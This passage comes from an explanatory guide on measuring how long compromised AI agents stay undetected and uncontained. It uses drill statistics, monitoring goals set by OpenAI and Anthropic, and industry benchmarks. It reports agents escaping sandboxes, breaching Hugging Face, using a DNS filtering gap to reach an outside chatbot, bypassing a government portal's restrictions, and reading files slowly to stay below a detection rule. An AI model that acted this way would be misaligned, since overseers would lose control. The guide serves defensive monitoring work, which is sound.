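| False alarms | 39 in 13 weeks, or 3 a week |
| Target | At most 5% of compromises last longer than 66 min 40 s |
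| Result | 21% (95% interval 13% to 30%), target missed |

The next table gives points on the three survival curves, then the percentiles with confidence intervals of at least 95%. A chart of the full curves would go beside it.

| | Detection delay | Containment latency | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Still open after 5 min | 70% | 50% | 92% |
| After 15 min | 40% | 25% | 62% |
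| After 30 min | 24% | 13% | 40% |
| After 1 h | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| After 4 h | 8% | 0% | 9% |
| After 24 h | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 50th percentile | 11 min (8 to 16 min) | 5 min (4 to 8 min) | 23 min (17 to 31 min) |
| 90th percentile | 2 h 20 min (52 min to 11 h 30 min) | 41 min (24 min to 1 h 25 min) | 3 h 20 min (1 h 35 min to 12 h 5 min) |
| 95th percentile | 9 h 10 min (3 h 5 min to over 24 h) | 1 h 15 min (41 min to 2 h 50 min) | 9 h 25 min (3 h 40 min to over 24 h) |

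The containment column covers only 96 drills because a compromise that nobody detects has no containment latency. If a team reported only its median containment latency of five minutes, the figure would be accurate but would leave out the four undetected compromises, which were its worst cases.

| Group | Drills | Never detected | Longer than 66 min 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 50 | 0 | 5 (10%) |
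| Stolen token | 30 | 3 | 12 (40%) |
| Agent exceeds its orders | 20 | 1 | 4 (20%) |
| Office hours | 24 | 0 | 1 (4%) |
| Nights and weekends | 76 | 4 | 20 (26%) |

The overall 21% depends on the mix of scenarios. If half of real compromises were stolen tokens and 30% were planted instructions, the same results for each scenario would give an overall figure of 27%.

The page ends with the longest cases:

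- In three of the missed drills, the tester used a stolen token directly at the storage service, whose log feeds no detection rule.
- In the fourth, an agent opened salary files slowly enough to stay below a rule's limit.
- In the slowest detected drill, the alert waited in a queue through a Saturday night, and the exposure lasted 12 h 5 min.
- Staff contained one real compromise after 26 minutes. An audit found the other, a stolen token, after 19 days.

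If the drills resembled real compromises, there would be about an 8% chance that at least one of two real ones would stay undetected for a day. The 19-day case suggests that the drills are too easy but doesn't prove it.

### From a harm to a target

The company's target comes from a specific harm, unlike Abid and Nanda's bands of 10 and 20 minutes. It takes four steps:

1. Choose the harm. Here it is the copying of all 100,000 customer records.
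2. Estimate the shortest time in which an agent could do it. At 1,500 records a minute, this is 66 min 40 s.
3. Choose the share of compromises in which the company will tolerate that harm. Suppose it expects three compromises a year, a full copy would cost €2 million, and it accepts an expected loss of €300,000 a year. The share is 300,000 / (3 × 2,000,000) = 5%.
4. Require S(66 min 40 s) for the exposure time to be no more than 5%.

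The target depends heavily on which harm it is meant to prevent. In OpenAI's account of the July incident, live production credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first disclosed a file. The agents first ran an operating-system command on a Hugging Face server 11 h 29 min after that disclosure, and they downloaded source code 44 h 12 min after it. A company in that position would need a target in minutes to keep its credentials from spreading, but could protect its source code with a target in hours.

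If no realistic response is fast enough, the team can slow the harm. Capping the copying at about 417 records a minute would stretch it to four hours and cut the invented company's failures from 21% to 9% with no change in its response, but the company would still miss the target. It never detects 4% of its drills, so faster containment alone can't bring S(t) below 4% during the watch. That leaves only one percentage point of the target for slow cases.

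Many teams prefer separate targets for detection and containment because different people are responsible for them. But stage percentiles don't add, so meeting each target in 95% of compromises doesn't guarantee that 95% will stay within the sum of the two targets. If the late detections and late containments occur in different incidents, up to 10% of compromises could exceed that sum.

To guarantee that 95% of incidents meet the target for total time, the shares allowed to miss the detection and containment targets must add up to no more than 5%. The team could require 97.5% at each stage, or 96% for detection and 99% for containment. This is stricter than necessary when a quick containment makes up for a slow detection. Setting the target on the exposure time is simpler, and the team can still use the stage figures to see how that time divides between detection and containment.

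### OpenAI's two 30-minute goals

In August 2026, OpenAI set goals for both detection and containment in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

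The second goal makes a pause the default when staff are unsure, but the two clocks leave out several parts of the exposure:

- The first clock starts only when the monitoring surfaces the activity. The monitoring has several stages, from detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token to slower automated investigators, and OpenAI doesn't specify which stage counts.
- The second clock ends with a decision to pause. It excludes the time until the last copy stops and the last credential expires.
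- Neither goal covers a compromise that the monitor misses. IT Brief Australia reports OpenAI's admission that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in real-world use.
- Neither goal has a percentile, so it's unclear whether OpenAI would be satisfied with meeting it half the time or 99% of the time.

Coverage is also limited. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more powerful Astra models, it requires monitoring for all use that involves tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

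If a team only just meets both goals, an agent that makes one call every two seconds would make 1,800 calls between when the monitor surfaces its activity and when the team decides to pause it. That delay may be acceptable for a slow harm, but it is too long for a harm as fast as the spread of credentials in 26 minutes, unless the monitor detects an earlier step.

Goals can also be misreported as facts. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a flagged process "is immediately halted" if teams can't clear it within 30 minutes, but OpenAI wrote only that it expects staff to pause the process.

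### Later results

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. During training, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

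The alert therefore took at most half the time OpenAI allows for one, yet the exposure lasted up to about 2 h 48 min, more than 90% of it after the alert. Checking whether the run had stopped, a few minutes after the shutdown should have worked, would probably have prevented most of the exposure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough.

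Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* repeats the 15 minutes and the three minutes but omits the two and a half hours. Its readers could easily conclude that the whole incident was under control after 18 minutes.

The same article reports a replay of the July activity through OpenAI's expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI probably measured from an escape on the night of 9 July, although an agent had already reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July. An alert half an hour after that earlier escape would have come 76 hours before the first disclosure by Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI would be unlikely to describe that as "more than 30 hours".

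If so, the alert came no later than 22:38 on 9 July. Measured from 8 July, the detection delay could be as long as 46 h 32 min instead of 30 minutes. Even that would have been much shorter than the actual eleven and a half days.

### Figures from Anthropic and Hugging Face

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a defence that relies on blocking instead of a deadline. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The post sets no target in minutes, which a successful block makes unnecessary. It also doesn't report the share of escapes that the classifier misses or the number of harmless tasks it ends, and a reader would need both figures to judge the defence.

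Anthropic's earlier record was poor. For most evaluations, it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. In a letter to the company, US congressman Casar (2026) cites Anthropic's account that the earliest of its three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months. The review that found it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic's routine monitoring would therefore have taken at least that long to detect it.

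Hugging Face promises to page a responder "in minutes" but gives no number or percentile, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it keeps the promise.

### Why industry benchmarks do not transfer

Without comparable figures for agents, a manager may turn to the two best-known benchmarks for ordinary intrusions.

| | Mandiant, *M-Trends 2026* | IBM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Median dwell time of 14 days | Mean of 183 days to identify and 64 to contain, 247 in all |
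| Source | Mandiant's own investigations in 2025 | Survey of 602 organisations |
| Part of the exposure | Compromise to detection | Both intervals |

The IBM figures come from SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) gives the sample size and notes that the incidents occurred between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM's containment times may also be too long, because earlier editions of the report counted the time until the company had restored service.

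The two benchmarks may be consistent even though IBM's time to identify a breach is 13 times Mandiant's, because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. A log-normal distribution with a median of 14 days and a mean of 183 would have a 95th percentile of about 580 days, which is plausible for intrusions. The samples also differ, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from comparing a mean with a median.

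Small changes in either figure mean little. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls the 2.5% rise in IBM's mean, about six days, the first after five years of improvement. If the durations have a standard deviation as large as their mean, the standard error of the 247-day mean is about ten days, so chance could easily explain a six-day rise.

Mandiant's median depends on which clients hire it, and Mandiant attributes the latest rise to long-hidden intrusions. In a sample of ten intrusions, if six last 5 days and four last 122, the median is 5 days. If one of the short cases is replaced by a long one, the median rises to 63.5 days, even though nobody's monitoring has changed.

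The median also includes compromises that the victims didn't detect themselves. According to Kutscher, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 investigations, up from 43% a year earlier. In the other 48%, the dwell time presumably ended when someone outside the organisation told them.

The greatest danger of using these benchmarks for agents is that they make almost any result look good. A company that detects every compromise within a day can claim to be 14 times faster than Mandiant's median, but an agent that can copy the customer database in 67 minutes will already have finished. Both benchmarks also cover mostly human intruders, and neither can include intrusions that nobody found.

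North Korean IT workers, one of Mandiant's subgroups, may be a closer comparison. They get remote jobs under false identities and then misuse the access their employers gave them, much as a compromised agent misuses permitted tools. Kutscher puts their median dwell time at 122 days. The comparison suggests that misuse of legitimate access is hard to notice, though it doesn't show how fast an agent works.

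### How teams game the figures

Once managers reward a figure, staff can improve it without making anyone safer, often without meaning to. For example, if the clock starts when an engineer declares an incident, she has a reason to wait until she is certain.

Declaring an incident late shortens the reported containment latency. For example, if OpenAI dated detection to the incident it opened on 5 July instead of the alert of 27 June, its containment latency would be more than a week shorter. An auditor can check for this by searching for earlier alerts that involve the same agent or credential.

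Closing a case too early also shortens the measured time. OpenAI could have recorded a quick containment when its rebuilt package service came online on 6 July, but an agent got out again two days later. Warning signs include repeat incidents within days, records without a verification time, and a cluster of times just below the target. If 30 cases take between 25 and 30 minutes and only two take between 30 and 35, someone is probably closing cases early to meet a 30-minute target.

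Easy drills can let a company meet a target it would otherwise miss. If the invented company had drilled only during office hours, it would have reported 4% of cases over the limit and met its 5% target. Readers should be suspicious if every drill succeeds or all the drills use the same script.

The company could also exclude the four missed drills as "invalid tests", which would reduce its 95th percentile for exposure from 9 h 25 min to 4 h 5 min. To prevent this, someone outside the team should keep a list of all authorised drills and compare it with the number of cases in the report.

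The false-alarm count can also hide real compromises. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The same mistake in an alert queue would overstate the detector's false-alarm rate and make the detection record look better than it should. A second reviewer can estimate how common such mistakes are by checking a random sample of dismissed alerts.

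### Legal clocks that start at awareness

Reporting laws also set deadlines, which usually run from when the company learns of the incident. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU AI Act's general limit for high-risk systems is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, with shorter limits for the most serious cases. These laws cover only certain serious incidents, so many agent compromises would not trigger any of these deadlines.

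A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident covers only the reporting delay, so the company can meet it even after months of undetected exposure. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. Those three months could be mostly detection delay or mostly reporting delay, depending on when OpenAI found out.

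Reporting deadlines also give companies a reason to delay declaring an incident, because the deadline is counted from its official discovery. An alert may reach the on-call engineer days before managers and lawyers agree that the incident meets a legal definition. Companies should timestamp that decision separately in the incident record and leave the detection time unchanged.

### Questions to ask about someone else's figure

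Suppose a supplier claims that it "responds to agent compromises in 15 minutes". A buyer could ask:

1. What had the agent already done when the 15 minutes began?
2. Could the agent, a copy of it or one of its credentials still do anything when they ended, and how did the supplier check?
3. Is 15 minutes a goal, a mean, a median or a limit that 95% of cases met?
4. How many cases is it based on, and how many of those were drills?
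5. How many planted compromises did nobody detect, and how long did the supplier watch for them?
6. What happened in the three slowest cases, including any that the supplier left out?
7. What was the result at three o'clock on a Sunday morning?
8. How many false alarms did the same detector raise at the same setting?
9. Which harm takes longer than 15 minutes, and which takes less?
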